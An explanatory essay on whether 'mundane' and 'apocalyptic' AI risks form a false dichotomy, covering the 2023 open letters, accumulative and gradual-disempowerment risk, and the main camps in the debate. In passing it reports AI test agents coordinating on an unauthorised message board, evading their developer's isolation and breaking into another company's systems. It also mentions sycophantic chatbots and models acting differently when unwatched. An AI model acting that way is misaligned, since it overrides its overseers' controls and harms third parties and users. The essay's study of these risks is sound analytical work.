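# Mundane and apocalyptic AI risk: whether the choice is a false dichotomy, and which camps are heard

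## What the dispute is about

Some people worry about the damage that existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs. Others fear that more capable systems could kill people on a vast scale or end human control over the future. Journalists, researchers and officials often treat these worries as rival positions, one "mundane" and the other "apocalyptic", and ask which deserves attention. People also disagree about whether anyone has to choose between them. The dispute reached the general public in 2023 and broke out again in the autumn of 2026.

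### The risks and the people who study them

Present harms are damage that AI systems already cause or are about to cause. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) lists several, including fraud in which a criminal clones a voice to talk someone's parents out of their savings.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to death or damage on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes it much easier to design a biological weapon.

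Existential risks are risks of catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. One example is an AI system that improves itself until nobody can stop it and then kills everyone. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, define risk as professional risk managers do, as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence. On a grid of likelihood against impact, they tentatively put bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and a runaway AI that causes extinction at low likelihood and very high impact. Two people can accept that both risks exist and still rank them differently, because they disagree about the probability or about how to weigh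 it. A low probability alone does not settle the ranking, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected eight million deaths.

Two research and advocacy communities have formed around these concerns. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use. Its members draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and they look for the causes of biased decisions in institutions and their history as well as in code. AI safety focuses on keeping increasingly capable systems under control and preventing catastrophe. It grew out of philosophical work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more intelligent than people. Its technical researchers look for ways to give systems the goals their makers intend, supervise them and inspect how they work. These descriptions follow *Mind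 the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025).

The names cause some of the trouble. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that reserving "safety" for the prevention of extinction implies that a biased police system threatens no one's safety. "Ethics" is misleading too, since concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position. The older labels "short-term" and "long-term" are no better, because discrimination will not go away soon and a system that escapes control might do serious damage within a decade.

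### From the pause letter to the *Nature* editorial

The communities were in conflict before 2023, but few outsiders had noticed until the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the early signatories included more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders. The total later passed 31,000.

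The letter covered mundane as well as apocalyptic risks. Its drafters first asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs. They then asked whether to build minds that might replace humans and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. In support, they cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a landmark 2021 AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models.

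Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said that the letter served the priorities of the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. It attributed the harms to the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. On this view, a warning about uncontrollable "digital minds" neglects present harms and also blames the technology instead of the people responsible.

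The second warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by that day, according to Goudarzi. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

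The organisers' statement on extinction was a single sentence, which left no room to mention bias or fraud. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they called it crucial to address harms people around the world already feel. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with misinformation and malicious use while also confronting the threat to human existence. Newspapers mostly carried the statement itself.

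Critics responded at once, and Sætra and Danaher sort their objections to the two documents into five types: the risks are speculative; the warnings divert attention from real harms; the signatories are manoeuvring to avoid regulation; precaution would deprive society of the benefits of AI; and the warnings feed hype. Only the second is about attention, and a critic could drop it and still object to the statement on the other four grounds.

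The journal *Nature* took up the complaint about attention in late June, in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that fear of extinction distracts from actual harms and suits technology companies. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes their verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The dispute has kept this form since, with one side calling for attention to present harms instead of extinction and the other asking why people can't attend to both.

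### The quarrel in autumn 2026

The case for putting nearer harms first still had respectable defenders well after the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that researchers and policymakers should give most of their time to more urgent problems, though someone will eventually have to deal with existential risk. Its argument rests partly on a judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That judgement has aged badly, since by September 2026 Axios was reporting that frontier models had made great leaps in autonomy and in their ability to speed up AI research.

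The dispute revived that month when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Anyone who accepts that figure can't treat extinction as a low-likelihood risk, as Sætra and Danaher tentatively did in 2023. Bernie Sanders, a US senator, had proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, and was gathering colleagues for a briefing on the dangers.

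The replies made arguments similar to those in the 2023 editorial. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse by bringing the leading companies money and power. In an October article for the magazine *Prospect*, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

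Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the complaint in November, in an Axios interview with Mills (2026), *Wharton's Mollick*. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he said, but added that the subject was "stealing all the attention" from effects on jobs and much else. Mollick accepts the catastrophic risk but objects to how much people talk about it, which makes it hard to sort people into two groups.

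### Three claims in one

A false dichotomy presents two options as if they were the only ones and ruled each other out, when a person could take both, or something else. Suppose a councillor tells a town that it must either fill its potholes or inspect its ageing bridge. This is a false dichotomy if the town can afford both. But if it has one road crew and no money for another, it may really have to choose, even if the two problems are closely connected.

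"Mundane versus apocalyptic" is harder to judge than the councillor's choice, because people who use the opposition, or attack it, may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The separate-kinds claim: present harms and catastrophic risks are risks of two exclusive kinds, with different causes and different cures.
2. The two-camps claim: the people who worry about AI divide into two groups, each with its own main fear, its own standard of evidence and its own preferred remedy.
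3. The distraction claim: attention and resources that go to one side come out of what the other would have had. In the usual version, existential risk takes them from present harms.

Any of these claims can fail while another holds, as the town shows. If water from blocked drains is eroding both the road and the bridge, the dangers share a cause and the separate-kinds claim fails. The two-camps claim can still hold, because the residents may have formed a pothole association and a bridge association that never speak to each other. Whether the distraction claim holds depends on the budget. If the town has only one repair crew, every day spent on the bridge is a day lost to the potholes, but a national grant that the town may spend only on bridges takes nothing away from pothole repairs. The separate-kinds claim can also hold while the two-camps claim fails. If the danger to the bridge is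 a passing ship, it has nothing to do with drains, yet every resident may worry about both the bridge and the potholes.

Writers on AI combine the claims in this way, often without saying so. Mollick accepts the distraction claim and is himself a counterexample to a strict version of the two-camps claim. Roytburg and Miller find two research communities that seldom work together, but hold that the communities' perspectives "are not mutually exclusive". Bristow and colleagues call the division into camps a "false binary", but they list how far the two sides compete for the same resources as one of the real disagreements. Price comes closest to rejecting all three claims, but still accepts that time and money are finite and that someone has to allocate them.

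The retort "false dichotomy" often fails to answer complaints about which risks get attention. Showing that a careless company can cause both discrimination and disaster doesn't establish that newspapers have space for both. A critic of the pause letter can accept that the risks share a cause and still object to the headlines. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude from a shortage of attention that the risks are unrelated, or that a person who fears one must be indifferent to the other.

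Each claim therefore needs its own test. The separate-kinds claim depends on how harms come about and whether small ones can build up into large ones. The two-camps claim depends on what people say they fear and whom they work with. The distraction claim depends on what happens to concern, coverage and money for present harms when extinction is in the news. Whose fears reach the press, funders and legislation is a separate question that these tests can't settle, because a community can be small or wrong and still influence a government.

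## Whether present harms and catastrophe are separate kinds of risk

Geoffrey Hinton described present harms and catastrophe as separate kinds of risk in 2023, after he left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. He told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites the interview as one example of how people commonly sort AI risks by how far the damage spreads and whether society could recover, but seldom ask how the risks in one group affect those in the other.

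Hinton could be right about severity even if the risks are not separate kinds. A gas leak is far less serious than an explosion, but it can cause one. Present harms and catastrophes are separate kinds only if they have different causes and solutions, and most risks clearly belong to one group or the other.

### Four scales behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used the older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", and found four distinctions mixed together:

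- Capabilities: whether the concern is about existing AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come now or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether the effects are particularly large in scale.

These are choices about what to research, but the same scales can describe the risks. All four are matters of degree. AI systems can improve a great deal before they reach anything like superintelligence, and effects that arrive in five or ten years fall between immediate and remote.

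The labels cause trouble because a writer can switch from one scale to another without noticing. In a guide to AI policy careers, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is already grappling with, and long-term issues as those that depend on much more advanced AI. A slow effect of today's systems fits neither definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for instance, whether unfair algorithms already in use could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Researchers who equate "long-term" with "superintelligent" are likely to miss that question.

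A similar confusion arose in 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Etzioni had used evidence about when the danger might arrive to answer a claim about how bad it might be.

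The scales tend to go together. People who look for the most extreme effects of AI usually have to speculate, and people who insist on well-understood problems mostly study existing systems. This is probably why two groups seemed natural. But there are exceptions, including some of the most important risks.

### Five cases

Here is roughly where five cases fall on the four scales. People who expect faster or slower progress in AI would place some of them differently.

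| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Existing | Immediate, with possible effects on inequality for decades | High, because auditors can compare applicants | Small in scale, unless many employers use the same tool |
| A minor who comes to harm after using a companion chatbot | Existing | Immediate | High for the harm, often lower for the chatbot's part in it | Grave for one family |
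| Mass job loss | Existing to much more advanced | Over years or decades | Low to moderate | Very large |
| AI-aided cyberattacks on infrastructure | Existing and improving | Immediate to several years away | High for ordinary attacks, low for the worst ones | Anything from a local outage to a catastrophe |
| The break-in by AI agents in July 2026 | Frontier models of the time | Immediate | High for the event, low for what it implies | Far short of catastrophe, but possibly extreme with more capable agents |

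The hiring tool and the chatbot fit the "present harms" category well enough, but mass job loss fits neither category. Existing systems can replace some workers, but replacing most of them would take more capable systems, and the effects would range from hardship in particular households to a change in who holds power. Cyberattacks also fit neither category because they vary widely in scale. An attacker can use the same skills to lock a dentist's files or shut down a power grid.

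In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts their number at roughly 700 and adds that OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

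By the usual tests this was a near-term event, because existing systems did it, it harmed a real company, and investigators documented it. But the agents evaded their developer's controls and worked together, which is exactly what AI safety researchers had worried about when critics called the worry speculative. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it made part of an "apocalyptic" fear much more certain.

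Expert opinion doesn't divide neatly into two groups either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 specialists rate 24 AI risks on a single scale of severity. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment. The average was at least 5 per cent for each of the 24 risks, including discrimination.

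These percentages deserve little trust as forecasts. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and a loss of $100 billion is far from extinction. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date. The way the experts spread probability across outcomes is more informative than the exact figures. They gave substantial probability both to moderate harm and to catastrophe, often for the same risk. If unemployment could cause either moderate or catastrophic harm, it makes little sense to always classify it as "mundane".

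### How smaller harms might end in catastrophe

One problem for the claim that present harms and catastrophe are separate kinds of risk is that the same risk can range from small to large. It would be a more serious problem if small harms helped to cause large ones.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. Decisive existential risk is the chance that a single abrupt, overwhelming event causes such a catastrophe. The usual illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It prevents people from switching it off and takes over the world's resources, because both steps help it make more paperclips. Humanity dies as a side effect, and present harms such as biased hiring do not contribute.

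Accumulative existential risk is the chance that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock that it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this route with a scenario set in 2040. The first four developments below happen side by side, and the rest follow in order:

1. Personalised propaganda and fabricated evidence spread so widely that people can hardly hold a rational public debate.
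2. Criminals take over ordinary household devices and use them to attack power and communications networks.
3. Governments watch their citizens more closely. Citizens trust them less and begin to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
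6. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
7. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The cyberattack in step 5 is a huge event in its own right, so the smaller harms don't add up to a catastrophe by themselves. What they do is make the attack harder to survive. In simplified form:

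chance of collapse = chance of the shock × chance that society fails to recover from it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on this scale has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given decade. If a healthy society would fail to recover from one such attack in a thousand, the chance of collapse is 1 in 10,000. If fraud, distrust and unemployment raise the failure rate to one in fifty, the chance of collapse rises twentyfold to 1 in 500, even though the attack is no more likely.

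The argument then depends on whether present harms affect recovery that much and whether the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points out that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reply to the view that a crisis would stay in one region, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be irreversible, since civilisation survived the pandemic.

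Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that requires neither a shock nor an AI system that tries to seize power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions depend on people. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

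AI could remove this dependence one sensible decision at a time. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so. Wages fall as a share of income, so households have less to spend and businesses have less reason to serve them. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to its citizens. If AI also runs the police and the army, even an unpopular government has little reason to fear that its own forces will turn against it.

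The obvious remedies may carry their own risks. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would relieve poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth lobbying against any limits. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose control over where society goes. In the harsher one, they eventually struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

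On this account, job loss is both a present harm and the mechanism of an existential catastrophe. Other papers also link job loss to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to the loss of paid work, and then to people being unable to afford to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the loss of economic leverage as a step towards the loss of political influence.

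Losing influence is not enough for an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that people must also have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing about how people might gradually lose influence than about why they could never recover it.

Jedlička (2026) criticises this weakness in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as passive. In reality people organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded protection from AI in 2023. The European Union, with its stronger job protections, may also absorb mass unemployment better than the United States, in which case disempowerment might never become global.

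The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries, but it counts against anyone who treats disempowerment as the default. Still, it offers limited reassurance. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need human workers. They also expect states with advanced surveillance to stop protests before they become a threat. If they are right, resistance has its best chance while institutions still depend on human labour, and success in 2023 is weak evidence that resistance would succeed in 2040.

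### What would show that harms add up

None of this establishes that present harms are building up towards a catastrophe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* why the evidence is hard to get. Someone might keep asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the replies may make it harder for the user to consider other interpretations. A safety test that inspects one answer at a time would find nothing wrong. If the user is isolated, it would also be hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the isolation or the isolation led the user to the chatbot.

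Experiments that last for weeks can separate these explanations, and so far the results are mixed. Li and colleagues describe one in which three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. In a four-week study, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the study can't show that the extra use caused the worse outcomes.

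The largest body of data comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million of them for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt values that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, a distorted picture of reality, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of that order, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce tens of thousands of severe cases daily. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

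Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations more highly than average. Both findings would be expected if the harm were growing and commercial pressure favoured it. But the trend comes only from conversations on which users gave feedback, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. For privacy reasons, the study also looked at each conversation on its own, so it can't follow one person through a year of conversations, as a test of accumulation requires.

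Even solid proof that chatbots wear down people's judgement would cover only the first part of the route to catastrophe. To support the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would also need to find that:

- places where AI spread sooner later lost more public trust, or more influence over government, than otherwise similar places;
- places with such losses recovered more slowly from blackouts, financial crises or other shocks;
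- the losses persisted after people tried to reverse them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring workers' share of national income, the share of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how well elections still influence what governments do. If workers' share of income fell sharply and governments remained just as responsive to voters, the link they propose between economic and political power would look weak. Oil-rich states offer only a partial test today, because they still need human officials and soldiers.

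Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations as a next step. A simulation can test whether the scenario is coherent and show which assumptions matter most, but it can't show that the real world works that way. For now, the accumulative route is a plausible hypothesis with some evidence for its early steps and almost none for its last one.

### What still sets existential risk apart

Irreversibility is the clearest difference that remains. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, the bank can change the decision, pay compensation and fix the software. Many present harms, such as the death of a child, cannot be repaired, but other people can still find out what went wrong and protect others. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and after permanent disempowerment, people might understand it but have no power to correct it.

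This also limits what anyone can know in advance. An auditor can measure how a hiring tool treats women and men by sending it thousands of matched applications, but nobody can study a sample of human extinctions. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement among experts about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime. Near misses help somewhat. The July 2026 break-in is good evidence that agents can escape their developer's controls, but not of how often such an escape would end in disaster. Regulators can improve the rules for hiring tools by trial and error, but they would have to get the rules for preventing extinction right without ever having seen a failure.

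People also disagree about how much future generations matter. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that some researchers may feel a special obligation to people alive today, or to the worst off among them. Suppose one policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and another is certain to save 100,000 people from present harms. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the first policy saves 8,000 lives on average, so the second is better. If one also counts 800 billion people who might live in the future, the first policy saves 808,000 on average and is better. Better data about AI won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to value outcomes, and two people can have it while agreeing about what causes the risk.

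Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. An unfair loan decision wrongs the applicant even if it has no wider consequences, and an official who cared about bias only as a possible first step towards collapse would have no reason to correct such a decision. Eliminating every present harm would also not eliminate catastrophic risk, because an engineered virus or a runaway AI system could still strike a country with fair banks, honest media and full employment.

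The claim that present harms and catastrophe are separate kinds of risk is still false as stated, because too many risks lie between the two groups and the groups share causes. For example, a company that rushes to release a system before its rivals may release a biased one or an uncontrollable one. The two groups also share some remedies. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards in a general-purpose model can reduce many risks at once. The claim would be false even if the accumulative hypothesis were wrong and small harms never built up into a collapse, because cyberattacks would still range from trivial to catastrophic.

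Outcomes humanity can't recover from still differ from all others, and may justify precautions on weaker evidence than people would normally accept. But this narrower distinction between outcomes can't be used to sort the hazards themselves into mundane and apocalyptic, because the same agent, cyberattack or wave of redundancies might lead to either kind of outcome.

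## The camps and what each of them fears

According to the two-camps claim, people who worry about AI form two groups, each with its own main fear, standard of evidence and remedy. Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes behind this claim to argue against them. In the "Ethics" stereotype, people care about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, look for social causes, and dismiss recent claims about AI's abilities as hype. In the "Alignment" stereotype, people care about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, think the hype is justified, and follow effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

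If the claim were right, someone's main fear would be enough to predict their remedy. For the five positions below it isn't.

| Position | Main fear | Who or what would cause it | Who would suffer | What counts as evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics critics | Discrimination, exploitation and corporate power | Companies and the institutions that buy from them | People with little power, first | Documented cases, audits, workers' testimony | Legal limits on companies, organised labour |
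| Safety researchers near the frontier | Loss of control, misuse for weapons | Systems with unintended goals, companies in a race | Potentially everyone | Experiments on models, incidents, trends | Technical safeguards, testing, the ability to slow down |
| Advocates of a halt | Extinction | Anyone who builds superintelligence | Everyone | Reasoning about superintelligence, odd behaviour in existing models | An international ban or pause |
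| "AI as normal technology" | Accidents, misuse, inequality, concentrated power | People and institutions that use AI badly | Depends on the use | The history of earlier technologies, data on adoption | Resilience and ordinary regulation |
| Sceptics about doom | Specific dangers, and the effects of alarmism | Mostly human error and malice | Depends on the danger | How intelligence works, past predictions | Regulation without a ban |

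### AI ethics critics

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, argue that "artificial intelligence" is mainly a marketing term for several kinds of automation. In their view, an employer who wants to cut wages needs only software that sounds as if it can do the job. They regard promises of a machine utopia and warnings of extinction as two versions of the same sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, focuses more on market power. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) backs worker organising and firm legal limits that don't rely on companies to police themselves.

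These critics want evidence about identifiable victims, which nobody can provide for extinction. But if police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face-recognition match, that person can describe what happened, and a court can find out who bought the software.

Many critics also distrust the motives of people who warn about apocalyptic AI risk. Bender wrote in 2023, in a post that Bristow and colleagues cite, that AI would probably not hurt elites until it had hurt everybody else. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the interest in superintelligence to a group of ideologies they connect with eugenics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some signatories of the 2023 open letters ran AI companies and could have paused their own work, and that critics accused them of wanting to shut out competitors.

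Bad motives are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't make it false. The critics' low opinion of the technology is a bigger weakness. Some dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", but by November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Their complaint about power doesn't depend on AI being useless, though, because a company with a highly capable system can exploit people at least as easily as one with a bad one.

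### Safety researchers near the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They fear that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves. Each system would then help build a better one more quickly, while the people checking them would work no faster than before. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all the leading developers together, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

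Academics take this fear less seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers in universities were more likely than those in frontier laboratories to doubt that progress would become explosive. Laboratory staff may know more, since they see systems before release. People who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to apply for jobs there.

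Researchers in this group can experiment on existing models, for example by testing whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching. They then have to judge what the results imply for more capable models. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded an alignment non-profit, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic revived the public dispute, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press.

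People with this fear disagree about whether to work at the laboratories. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that worried employees should resign and warn the public. He wants to keep open the option of more careful companies getting ahead, using their lead to make a dangerous system safer, and releasing it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalistic race for dominance, because in both, people who think of themselves as the good guys build the dangerous system first.

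### Advocates of a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want nobody to build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals line by line. They train it until it behaves well, and it may end up with goals that nobody chose.
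2. A superintelligent system would pursue those goals very effectively, and most possible goals leave no particular reason to keep people alive.
3. People would lose a conflict with such a system and would get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop the work everywhere and monitor the computer chips it requires. PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for a treaty that would pause training of the most powerful general systems until developers can make them safe. The demand has some public support. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes researchers' complaints about competition between the companies and includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco that July.

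The first step is the best supported, because existing models do behave in ways their developers didn't intend. The other two depend on reasoning about a system that nobody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that waiting to observe one would be fatal. They also disagree with many laboratory researchers who share their fear. Those researchers hope that what they learn from testing this year's model will help with next year's. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons to fail once a system can outwit its testers, so they see further development as the danger, even when the developer is trying to make the system safe.

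Campaigners for a halt don't all ignore present harms either. PauseAI's own list of risks includes discrimination, job loss and disinformation alongside extinction.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. A laboratory can release a better model overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff and rearrange its work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them.

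Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be better than people at many tasks and still have only the access they give it. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, even if nobody knows how to give it the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. If criminals can use AI to find flaws in software, for instance, defenders should use it to find and fix the flaws first. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because this would concentrate power.

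A "normal" technology can still do harm. In a follow-up later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that it need not be mundane or predictable either. That November they wrote a joint article with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and, in one of its two endings, exterminates humanity. The two groups agreed that AI had been a normal technology so far, that a system able to do everything people can do would not be normal, and that developers had yet to solve alignment. They still disagreed about how soon such a system might exist.

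The normal-technology view allows capabilities to grow much faster than adoption, so fast progress in mathematics doesn't refute it. The July 2026 break-in is harder to reconcile with that view, because the agents got round the limits OpenAI had set. Automated AI research would be an even harder test, because a laboratory can adopt its own tools without waiting for hospitals and factories to change.

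### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026, Alexander, also a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and offered written arguments instead. He granted that AI's dangers were real but suggested that "doomerism" might be counterproductive.

Pinker first argues that people who predict doom wrongly imagine intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals, through dull and clever people, to an all-knowing machine. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

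Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Alexander added that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. AI models that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training.

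Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger models would not overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 solved that problem easily. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", shortly before several years of very rapid improvement.

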